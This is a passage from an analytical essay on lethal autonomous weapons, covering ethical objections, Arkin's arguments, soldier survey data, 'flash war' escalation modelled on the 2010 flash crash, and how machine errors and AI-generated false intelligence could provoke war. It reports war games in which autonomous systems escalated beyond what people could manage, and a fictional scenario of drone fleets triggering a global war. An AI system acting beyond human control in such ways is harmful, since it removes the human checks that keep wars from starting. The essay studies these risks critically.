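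That objection is about what computers can do, and software has changed a great deal since 2015. Modern systems learn from examples rather than working through a list of moral rules, so a machine might reach the same verdicts as a wise officer even if nobody had written down how. Its reliability would have to be tested, and the results of the household-robot experiments described earlier are not encouraging.

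The other objection applies even if the machine always reaches the right verdict. The philosophers argue that it still would not act for the right reasons, because it cannot take anything as a reason. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the law of war perfectly and kills only enemy fighters, but to whom their deaths mean nothing. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war. Purves and colleagues accept that a few sociopaths will get into any army, but they argue that deploying autonomous weapons would be more like a national policy of recruiting them.

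One reply is that an artillery shell has no reasons either, and the people who fire it supply them. The philosophers' answer depends on the machine choosing whom to kill. A gunner has a reason for picking a target. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has reasons for doing so, but may never know about the particular person it kills.

Their argument has an odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A cleverer mine that could recognise and spare civilians would be choosing its victims without moral reasons, so the objection applies to it and not to the ordinary mine. Purves and colleagues accept this, but they treat the objection as one consideration among several, which the lives saved could outweigh. They say that using autonomous weapons in general could likewise be right all things considered, if the weapons were significantly better than human soldiers.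 This makes the argument much more modest than its title suggests. It gives a government a moral reason against using even a machine that performs perfectly, but little help in deciding how many lives saved would outweigh that reason.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, reaches a firmer conclusion after reviewing two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. He thinks the case for letting machines select targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. But he objects that attackers owe their enemies some recognition as human beings, even in war, and that sending a robot to kill them fails to give it. Sparrow acknowledges that this argument is strongest if the robot itself is the killer. If it is only a tool, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, just as societies differ on which ways of treating the dead are disrespectful. He believes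 this is still enough to justify a ban. The objection may be less persuasive to readers who accept high-altitude bombing, since its victims may also receive little recognition.

### Arkin's reply and the soldiers' survey

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from how soldiers actually behave. He argues that machines will never be perfectly ethical in battle but could become more ethical than people. A machine feels no fear, anger or desire to avenge dead friends. It may have better sensors and can combine information from many sources faster. It need not share the human habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts expectations, which may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report any crimes.

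Arkin's best point in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. The firing-threshold formula from the previous section shows why this matters. If a soldier at a checkpoint values his own life as much as that of the driver of an approaching car, and a wrong guess will kill one of them, he should fire once the chance of an attack exceeds 50%. If only a robot is at risk, and its army considers losing it a hundredth as bad as killing an innocent driver, the robot should hold fire until the chance exceeds 99%. Arkin calls holding fire in this way a "first-do-no-harm" strategy.

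The benefit disappears if the robot is guarding a barracks full of soldiers, because an attack it missed would kill people. An army might also care more about an expensive robot, or about holding the checkpoint, than Arkin hopes. And some remotely operated weapons offer the same benefit with a human making the decision, as long as the radio link works.

For evidence on human behaviour, Arkin relies on a US Army survey from Iraq. A mental health team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines anonymously in the late summer and autumn of 2006. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, this was the first time such a team had looked at ethical behaviour, and commanders had asked for it in order to improve training. Arkin reports these results, among others:

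| Survey answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
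| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Well over a third of each group thought torture should be allowed in some circumstances, and just under 10% said their unit changed the rules of engagement to get a mission done. About 10% admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

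A Pentagon official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* gave a more reassuring reading, stressing that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them or mistreated anyone, and crediting leadership and training. That may have been right about torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the tenth who admitted misconduct, a figure that the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported near the top of its story.

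The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger and loss make soldiers behave worse, but it is much weaker evidence about decisions to fire. It mainly recorded attitudes, and its figure for misconduct counted kicking a person and breaking a door together. It didn't record how often troops shot someone unlawfully, and it came from one particularly violent period of one war. It also has no data on machines, so it can't show whether they would behave better than soldiers.

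Many civilian deaths have little to do with cruelty. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, they mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. A machine's lack of fear would help only if fear had caused the soldiers' mistake. If they erred because a sickle looks like a rifle from a distance, the machine would need to recognise objects better than they did.

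Arkin concedes much of this. He says that telling fighters from civilians and recognising the wounded are profound technical challenges. He describes his own work, tested in simulation, as "baby-steps", and expects success only in narrow situations, "not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards. He argues that if a machine eventually obeys the law better than soldiers do, there may be a moral duty to use it. People sometimes cite him as though he had shown that machines already obey the law better than soldiers.

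Perfect obedience is also a drawback when orders are criminal. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, and one of the objections Arkin lists as needing an answer is that armies may be reluctant to let robots do the same. A robot without anger will not start a massacre on its own initiative, but its lack of anger gives no protection if a commander orders one and its software cannot refuse.

### A human mistake used to defend human judgement

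In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes giving a mistaken order to fire. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement, and its machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

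Ramos still wants people to make such decisions. Ramos argues that machines may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but that in close combat on the ground "AI computes; it does not judge". For example, a child crouching by a road could be playing or planting a bomb.

The incident itself is poor evidence for this. Human judgement didn't prevent the mistake, and because every report Ramos received supported the same conclusion, an autonomous weapon with the same reports would probably have fired too. Ramos says that software which combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. This supports giving commanders better decision-support systems, although people tend to trust a machine's suggestions too much.

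Ramos's next action is more persuasive. He heard a panicked radio call and immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The commander knew who had ordered the shooting without anyone having to investigate a training dataset. Bell warns of a "responsibility gap" with autonomous weapons, in which the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander could each blame the others. Arkin replies that a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. A law could make the commander answerable for whatever the weapon does, but he might then be blamed for a fault he had no way of detecting, and punishing him may not prevent the next mistake.

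### If the machine makes fewer errors

People in these debates often confuse the complaint that a machine lacks moral understanding with the complaint that it produces worse outcomes. A machine can lack moral understanding without producing worse outcomes, just as a seat belt saves lives without caring about its passenger. Nor does moral concern guarantee a good outcome, since Ramos cared a great deal about his men and two of them were wounded.

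Suppose soldiers make 20 wrong attacks in a certain kind of operation and a machine would make 10. If the count is accurate, the arguments from proportionality and discretion become much weaker, because they depend on the machine doing worse. But the count has to include lawful but unwise attacks, such as shooting the girl with the goats or the lost patrol, which recognition tests leave out. Somebody would have to decide which attacks were wrong, and that takes the same moral judgement that the machine was supposed to do without. People would still need to use that judgement, but they would use it to choose the rules and mark the tests instead of to decide whether to fire.

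The arguments of Asaro, Sparrow, and Purves and colleagues do not depend on machines making more errors than humans, so a lower error rate does not refute them. Asaro holds that delegating the decision violates a duty even if it saves lives, but Purves and colleagues would accept delegation if the improvement were large enough. It seems hard to tell the families of ten dead people that those deaths were necessary so that a being with moral reasons could make the decision, and a small loss of respect for enemy fighters seems a weak reason to accept them.

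Arkin's points about fear and revenge matter most in daily fighting, but even an honest count from that fighting would reveal little about the rare decisions that could start a war. Those decisions often arise before any fighting, when the right response may be to do nothing and ask somebody else. A machine that outperformed soldiers in combat could still handle them worse than Petrov did.

People also differ from one another in a useful way. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Their officers had all trained under the same procedures, but only one centre obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. Copies of the same program, given the same order and data, would all have responded the same way.

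## How reasonable reactions by opposing machines can escalate

The Soviet officers stopped a chain of events by ignoring that mistaken order. Automated weapons on opposite sides of a border might be unable to disobey, and each would respond to the other's last action. If both sides' rules call for a reply slightly stronger than the action that prompted it, the force grows with every exchange, even if each side only meant to defend itself.

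A harmless case from 2011 shows how this works. Two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each used software to price a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. According to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, profnath's price changed once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and a few hours later bordeebook's changed to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense on its own. Slightly undercutting a rival attracts buyers. The biologist Michael Eisen, who spotted the pattern, guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin because it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

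But 0.9983 times 1.270589 is about 1.27, so the two rules together raised both prices by about 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $1 million would pass $23 million in about two weeks. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) reports that the price was over $1 million when Eisen found the book and peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed.

### A simple model of retaliation

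The same multiplication can describe two armies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that side A's weapons answer each hostile act with 1.2 times its force, and side B's answer with 1.1 times. A commander could defend either rule by arguing that a slightly stronger reply deters the next attack. If B fires one missile by mistake, A replies with 1.2 times the original force, and B answers that with 1.32 times the original force. Each pair of replies therefore multiplies the force by 1.32, and ten pairs multiply it by about 16.

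In general, if the two factors are *a* and *b*, the force after *n* exchanges is (*ab*)ⁿ times the original. It grows if *ab* is above 1 and dies out if *ab* is below 1, so one side can end the escalation without the other's cooperation. If A's factor is 1.2, the other side can do this by keeping its own factor below about 0.83.

Staying well below that limit greatly reduces the total force used, though. If B replies with 0.8 times the force of each attack, the product is 0.96 and the exchange dies out, but only after the two sides have used 55 times the force of the first shot. If B replies with half the force of each attack, the total is 5.5 times the force of the first shot.

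A rule of strictly equal retaliation isn't safe either, because each side has to estimate how hard the other hit it. If both overestimate by 10%, each exchange multiplies the force by 1.21, and ten exchanges increase it almost sevenfold. People make a similar mistake. Shergill and colleagues found that pairs of people who exchanged physical force escalated, apparently because each returned more than they had received. *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* tested pairs at higher levels of force and found that the escalation levelled off, although on that explanation it should have continued indefinitely. Most people who could see their partner also pushed back less than people with a curtain between them.

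So a constant factor is a simplification. The factor seems to fall for people as the force rises, perhaps without their noticing, but a weapon's would fall only if somebody had written that into its rules or if it ran short of ammunition.

### What speed changes

The booksellers' software completed one exchange a day, so somebody had weeks to look at the price. If the two armies complete an exchange every hour, their governments have ten hours to telephone each other before the tenth exchange is over, but if each exchange takes two seconds, they have only 20 seconds.

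A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to understand the situation and press a button would stop the exchange when the force had grown to 4 times its initial level, and one who needs 20 seconds would stop it at 16 times that level. After a minute, a single reply would require about 4,100 missiles, which no battery has, so the model applies only to the start of such a fight.

Altmann and Sauer, in *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, imagine a more abrupt escalation between two swarms of armed drones operating close to each other in a severe crisis. A coordinated attack by one swarm could destroy the other within seconds, so each side's software has to fire before the enemy destroys its weapons. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other swarm or a simple bug could set off a counterattack on an enemy that had not attacked.

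The firing-threshold formula shows why a sensible commander might accept this risk. If a commander considers losing the whole swarm nine times as bad as a mistaken attack, the swarm should fire once the chance of a real attack exceeds 10%. If the opposing commander reasons the same way, both swarms would be ready to launch a full attack even when the other side is probably not attacking, and each commander could cite the other's swarm as the reason.

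Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test an encounter between opposing swarms beforehand. An army can test its swarm against a copy of itself or against a guess at the enemy's software, but it won't have access to the software the enemy actually uses. Scharre makes the same point about competitors in general, and adds that anyone who works out how a predictable system behaves can manipulate it.

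### The crash of 6 May 2010

The standard evidence that competing programs can interact in fast, unplanned ways is the flash crash on the US stock market on May 6, 2010. Staff of the two main US market regulators investigated it and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. According to the report, worries about European debt had already pushed the main share indexes down by more than 4% that day when they fell another 5–6% within a few minutes.

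At 2.32 pm, a large investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Scharre explains that such a sale would normally have taken several hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

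High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding much for long, so their programs soon began to sell too. With few other buyers, they sold mostly to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' finding that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

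All this reselling increased trading volume, which made the big sell program sell faster because its rule tied its speed to volume. The price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Buy orders had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

The crash did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the days before. Their usual rules, which were profitable in an ordinary market, made this fall worse. Testing the programs on the previous week's trading would have revealed nothing wrong.

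A five-second pause ended the fall in E-Minis. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading at 2:45:28 so that buyers could come in. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate that trading reopened at 1056.75 and that the price reached 1097 within three minutes. The big sell program had helped to start the fall and was still running during the recovery, but its sales alone were not enough to keep prices falling once the pause had interrupted the rapid trading.

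Popular accounts of the 2010 flash crash get some details wrong. Altmann and Sauer credit the regulators' circuit breakers with suspending high-speed trading, but the market-wide breakers never triggered, and the pause that mattered was imposed by one exchange. *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, puts the fall at over 9% in five minutes, but that figure includes losses from earlier in the day.

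The cause is also still in dispute. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market through high-frequency trading programs. Scharre quotes an official at one of the regulators, who called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that contributed to the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined. If manipulation was one of them, the military equivalent would be a third party faking an attack to make two other countries' weapons fire on each other.

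### Where the market comparison fails

War is more dangerous than trading partly because it lacks two safeguards that exchanges have. Every trader on an exchange has to accept its rules, including a halt, but war, as Scharre puts it, has no arbiter to call "time out". Brown, Gould and Hamilton add that a circuit breaker works because the exchange controls it and the traders don't, and no one has that kind of control over two armies. They propose a treaty that would build one into both sides' weapons. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, whereas a missile strike can't be reversed. After the crash, they cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes before, including some at a cent a share.

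Other differences make war less prone to this kind of spiral. A trade takes effect almost at once, but a cruise missile covers about 250 metres a second. If the two armies' missile batteries are 200 kilometres apart, each flight takes about 13 minutes, and ten exchanges, each a strike and a reply, take more than four hours. But a side that fires back when it detects a launch, without waiting for the impact, removes much of this delay.

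Weapons also run out. If A and B in the earlier illustration have 20 missiles each, both will run short in the seventh exchange, about 14 seconds after the start. That would end the automatic part of the fight, but about 40 missiles would already be in flight or have landed, and the two governments would have to decide how to respond.

Armies can also give weapons defensive rules. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles adds nothing to the force against the other side, so its factor in the model is zero. Even a weapon that stops firing after its first reply ends the loop. Stopping can do harm in a market. During the crash, many automated traders paused because prices had moved too far, which left some shares with hardly any buyers and made them fall further. A weapon that pauses, by contrast, takes its own side out of the exchange, but the enemy may destroy it while it waits.

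Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, replies that competition will push armies to remove the pauses. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. Altmann and Sauer expect armies that want faster weapons to discard the double checks that caught false alarms during the Cold War. Those checks depended on having time, at least 10 to 30 minutes for a ballistic missile and hours for a bomber.

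This account of the incentives is plausible, but it doesn't apply equally to all weapons. An army gains a lot from shooting down a missile one second sooner, but much less from retaliating one second sooner against a base that will still be there in an hour. The pressure to reply instantly is strongest when waiting means losing the weapon, which is why Altmann and Sauer's example involves two swarms at close range.

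Scharre also doubts that defensive rules are easy to give to a machine. A soldier told to use force in self-defence but not to start a war will have a rough idea of what that means. The same instruction is harder to write into software, because approaching aircraft and radar signals can be part of either an attack or a show of force. Safeguards also do not stop the underlying behaviour. After regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, rapid price drops still tripped a handful on an average day, and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. An army that relied on similar safeguards would have to expect to need them regularly, and they would have to work each time.

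### The conditions, and where they hold today

A flash war requires several conditions at once. Both sides must have automated weapons that can respond within seconds and are authorized to strike back at the other side's forces, not just block an attack. Enough of these weapons must be within range of each other, and the two sides must have no shared means of stopping the exchange. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that their mechanism would not operate against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

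| Condition | Missile defence | Drone swarms | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated on both sides | In some cases, but armies seldom use the automatic modes | Not on a large scale | Partly |
| Replies within seconds | Yes | Only at close range | Yes |
| Authority to reply in kind | Usually not | Depends on the rules they carry | Unclear, since governments keep this secret |
| Enough weapons in range | Limited by the stock of interceptors | Possible | Yes, until the victim repairs the flaw |
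| No shared means of stopping | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Missile defence has the longest record, but Scharre says armies have not widely used its automatic modes in conflicts. These systems are unlikely to cause a flash war because they shoot at incoming weapons. However, Altmann and Sauer mention advanced systems that automatically target the source of incoming fire. If two enemies set up such systems within range of each other in automatic mode, they would come close to meeting all the conditions for a flash war with existing technology.

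Drone swarms would meet more of the conditions, but armies have not yet fielded them on the scale the scenario needs. In a 2016 test, the US military released 103 small drones that made collective decisions and flew in formation, but the test did not involve two armed swarms facing each other. Scharre says that Ukraine's front lines have tens of thousands of drones, but that people control most of them remotely and the drones don't really cooperate. He expects machine warfare along an entire front to be several decades away, partly because armies change slowly, so progress in software alone would not bring it much sooner.

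Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarises his view that cyber operations move at machine speed, while logistics slow down physical war. In 2016, Work named cyber and electronic warfare as the areas where the United States would let machines act on their own authority. But most automated cyber defences block an intruder or disconnect a computer without attacking anyone. Even if two countries' programs did attack each other, they would damage a lot of software, but somebody would still have to start a shooting war over it.

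People could also become part of an escalating exchange without formally giving up control. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) describes acceleration, rather than autonomy, as the defining feature of military AI so far, with commanders and political leaders keeping formal authority over force. Brown, Gould and Hamilton imagine software that warns of Russian tanks entering Lithuania or Poland and suggests several responses. A commander with only minutes to decide might accept the software's judgement. If officers on both sides did that, the exchange would resemble one between machines, but it would unfold over minutes, leaving more time for somebody to refuse or make a phone call.

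### Whether it has ever happened

There is no documented flash war, or even a near-miss in which opposing automated weapons escalated against each other until somebody stopped them. Altmann and Sauer deny that their argument is purely theoretical, but their examples of runaway interactions are the fly book and the stock market. A report by the research organisation CNA also argued that automated systems are likely to cause escalation, but The Forge, an Australian defence publication, criticises it for having no real cases.

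The lack of flash wars is only weakly reassuring, because the conditions for one have so rarely occurred together. Forty years of missile defence without one is little evidence of how two swarms with orders to strike back would behave, but it does suggest that armies can own very fast automatic weapons for decades without connecting them to a retaliation rule.

The most extreme version of the claim is a fictional scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). Governments show toughness by writing "red lines" directly into the software of their drone fleets. The automatic counterattacks are too strong, and each one crosses a deeper red line, until a global war kills almost everyone. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult in practice, and trying makes them look weak to their own people. Critch and Tsimerman present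 this as a possibility to avoid. Besides fast machines, it requires drone fleets numbering in the millions, drones that keep fighting as people die, and governments that fail to withdraw the rules after seeing their effects.

Some elements of this kind of escalation have appeared in real incidents. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence radar locked onto an American F-16, a day after a Patriot had shot down an allied aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died. The decision was reasonable because the pilot seemed about to be shot down, even though the radar belonged to the pilot's own side. Unlike in an escalation between machines, a person decided to fire, and the exchange ended after one shot.

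The Forge describes a longer sequence from 10 February 2018. An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and then attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli F-16s, so Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The Forge calls this uncontrolled escalation and reports that Russian intervention eventually calmed it. Each reply was stronger than the one before, much as in the model, but people decided on the Israeli strikes and had time to choose differently. The Forge also cites war games by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. That would lower the factor in the model, at least while people choose the reply.

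## How a machine's mistake could lead governments into war

Suppose the checkpoint gun has just killed the four soldiers who took a wrong turn, two days before the ceasefire. Neither government ordered or wanted the attack. Before it can lead to war, officials on both sides have to learn about it, work out who was responsible and whether it was deliberate, choose a response, and get the other side to understand that response.

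In an earlier example with invented numbers, one wrong attack in 1,000 led to war in ordinary times, compared with one in ten on a tense border. Splitting the path to war into four steps, again with invented numbers, shows where such a large difference could come from.

| Step | Ordinary times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The attack hits another country's people, and that country notices | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
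| Its leaders conclude that the attack was deliberate | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| They strike back | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| The exchange grows into a war | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| All four happen | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

War becomes a hundred times as likely in the crisis because tension raises the odds of every step, even though no single step becomes more than five times as likely. Autonomy can also change these odds, sometimes for the better.

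### Finding out what happened

A soldier who shoots the wrong person often learns of it within minutes and can report it, as Ramos did. An autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link can't report anything, so the government that deployed it may first hear of the attack from the victims' government. By then the other side's generals have had time to form a view of the attack, and the deploying government sounds evasive when it truthfully says it is still investigating.

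Remote control only partly solves this. Breaking Defense's account of a South China Sea wargame (2024) notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working. People on the scene get confused too. In December 2024, during operations against the Houthis in Yemen, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own jets. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a data link had been down for about three hours that evening, observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets it targeted were labelled "unknown".

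A machine could make a mistaken attack easier to explain. Its makers can have it send headquarters every image it records, with the label and score it gave each one, so that officials know within a minute what it fired at and why. The checkpoint gun's owners could then telephone the neighbouring government before it heard the news from the border.

The patrol's government can easily tell who killed its soldiers, because the gun stands at the other side's checkpoint. Drones are harder to trace because they have no pilot to capture and question, several countries may fly the same model, and a third party may have hacked the software.

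Governments can even respond to an attack that never happened. In August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a night attack by North Vietnamese boats, based largely on sonar and radar readings. There was almost certainly no attack, but President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress soon gave him broad authority to use force in Vietnam.

AI has made convincing false reports easier to produce. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, the kind that officers trust. Because the report described the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, American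 forces prepared to intercept the ship. Military planes were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

One of the anonymous sources told Lillis and Cohen that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and China might have responded with only a furious protest. The episode involved no autonomous weapon, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot was under direct human supervision. People caught the mistake, but only just before the operation.

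### Believing that it was an accident

If an autonomous gun fires on another country's forces by mistake, its owners can say so, and governments have accepted such explanations before. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised, and the United States treated the attack as an error. But the United States was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq war and did not want to fight Iraq. It would probably have been less willing to accept an apology from Iran for the same attack.

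A government that had attacked deliberately would also phone its neighbour to say the shooting was an accident. Suppose the neighbour initially thinks there is a 30% chance that it was. If every government would say "accident" whether or not it was true, the call should not change that estimate. The neighbour needs to see the government do something that a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do, such as switching off every gun of the same type along the border. If 80% of governments would do that after a real accident, but only 10% after a deliberate attack, seeing the guns switched off raises the estimate to 77%.

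Autonomy makes the excuse that an attack was an accident more plausible, since everybody knows that software fails, and therefore more useful to a liar. A government could order a small attack to test an opponent's reaction and then blame a bug, without needing a soldier to take the blame. Once governments expect this trick, they will also disbelieve a government whose weapon really did malfunction.

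Honest governments may not want to accept the risks of providing proof either. Switching off the guns leaves the border open in the kind of crisis the army bought them for. Handing over the guns' records could show the enemy how to fool them. The other side might not trust the records anyway, because it knows people can alter them. Defense One (2026) reports a warning from Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

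The mistake could also happen again. An army can send home a soldier who fired by mistake, but a software fault stays in every gun that runs the software until engineers find and fix it. If a second gun fires on the ambulance that comes for the bodies, the government that has just apologised will look either dishonest or unable to control its weapons.

### What hesitation tells an opponent

People in a confrontation reveal a lot about their intentions, partly without meaning to. A pilot may radio a warning, fly alongside and fire a burst wide of the target before aiming at it. Each step gives the other side a chance to turn back and shows how far the pilot is prepared to go. A long pause suggests that an officer is waiting for orders or is reluctant to shoot. A government that sends a crew probably cares about the outcome, because it is risking its own people's lives.

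When a drone fires after two seconds, the opponent can't tell whether its owners chose a harsh rule, set the threshold too low or never thought about the situation. Restraint is just as hard to interpret, since a drone that holds fire may have failed to recognise its target.

Engineers could program a drone to broadcast a warning and wait for a reply. A published rule, such as "we fire on anything that crosses this line", might be clearer than the behaviour of a nervous junior officer, but it would work only if the opponent believed the software contained it. If the rule included a ten-second delay, the opponent would also know it had ten seconds to attack.

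Human signals often fail as well. In a U.S. Department of Defense simulation of a conflict with China, the Chinese side moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. The American side took this as a show of resolve and sent missile submarines out of port. The Chinese side then deployed its own submarines as a signal, but the American side received no intelligence about them.

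An unclear response can do less harm than a clear one. In November 1983, during a very tense year, NATO held a large exercise called Able Archer. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that Soviet leaders worried it might be cover for a real attack. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs that some Soviet forces had gone on alert and chose not to recommend raising the American alert. He did not know how worried the Soviet leaders were, so luck played a part. A rule requiring the United States to match every alert would have given Soviet leaders another reason to expect an attack.

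### RAND's game with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the American research organisation RAND, used a wargame to examine how such signals might work between forces that include machines. The game was set in a future crisis in East Asia, with militaries widely using AI and autonomous systems. The people playing the two sides could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

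The players signaled resolve and commitment by putting their systems on different autonomous settings. A government might once have put its bombers on alert for the same reason. This kind of signal is risky because a player who gives machines more freedom in order to look determined also gives up some of the ability to stop them.

The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong said that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The report also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. But it found that allies may not see a switch from crewed to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment to defend them.

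RAND called this work exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen. The machines' behaviour depended on what the people running the game thought real weapons of this kind would do. Different players might have chosen more cautious settings. Players also know that nobody will die, which could make them bolder than real commanders.

To show that speed caused the escalation, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with fast machines in some games and slow ones in others. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Futures Lab at CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. They were designed as a randomised trial, and the players had at least ten years' experience in national security. But the games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not how quickly the rival's weapons reacted.

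### When the loss is only a machine

Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. The two governments agreed that Iran had fired but disagreed about whether the drone had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets and then called them off, saying the deaths he expected were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also suggested that an Iranian officer might have fired by mistake, and said a person on board would have made a big difference. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire on a crewed American aircraft nearby. Both sides seem to have treated the absence of a crew as a reason to keep the incident small.

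On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. One fighter struck the drone's propeller, and the operators had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The United States released video of the encounter, the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone, and neither side retaliated with force.

In Erik Lin-Greenberg's war games, players retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. This makes it more likely that the absence of crews mattered in the real incidents too. Trump and the Russians had many other reasons to avoid a war, but a game can change only the aircraft and keep the rest of the crisis the same.

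So governments probably respond less strongly when they lose a machine. But in both incidents people had attacked a machine, and the main worry about autonomous weapons is that a machine will kill people. The families of the four soldiers will not be any calmer because a machine fired the gun. They may be angrier, since the other side put none of its own people at risk.

Two peaceful outcomes are also very little evidence. If such incidents led to war one time in ten, two in a row would still end peacefully 81% of the time.

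Using drones may also lead to more incidents, because governments may send them to places where they would never risk a pilot, and opponents may shoot at drones more freely. If there were ten times as many incidents, each half as likely to escalate, war would be about five times as likely. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), which models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, describes existing research as unclear on whether governments with such weapons would become readier to use force.

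### Nuclear forces

A machine's mistake is most dangerous when the response could be nuclear. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in their *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that a machine could help cause such a war without launching anything or recommending a strike. It would only have to give information to leaders whose judgement is already poor when the numbers are very large.

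Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on a city offered a quicker end to the war and no more American troop deaths. Among participants told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to "psychic numbing", the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

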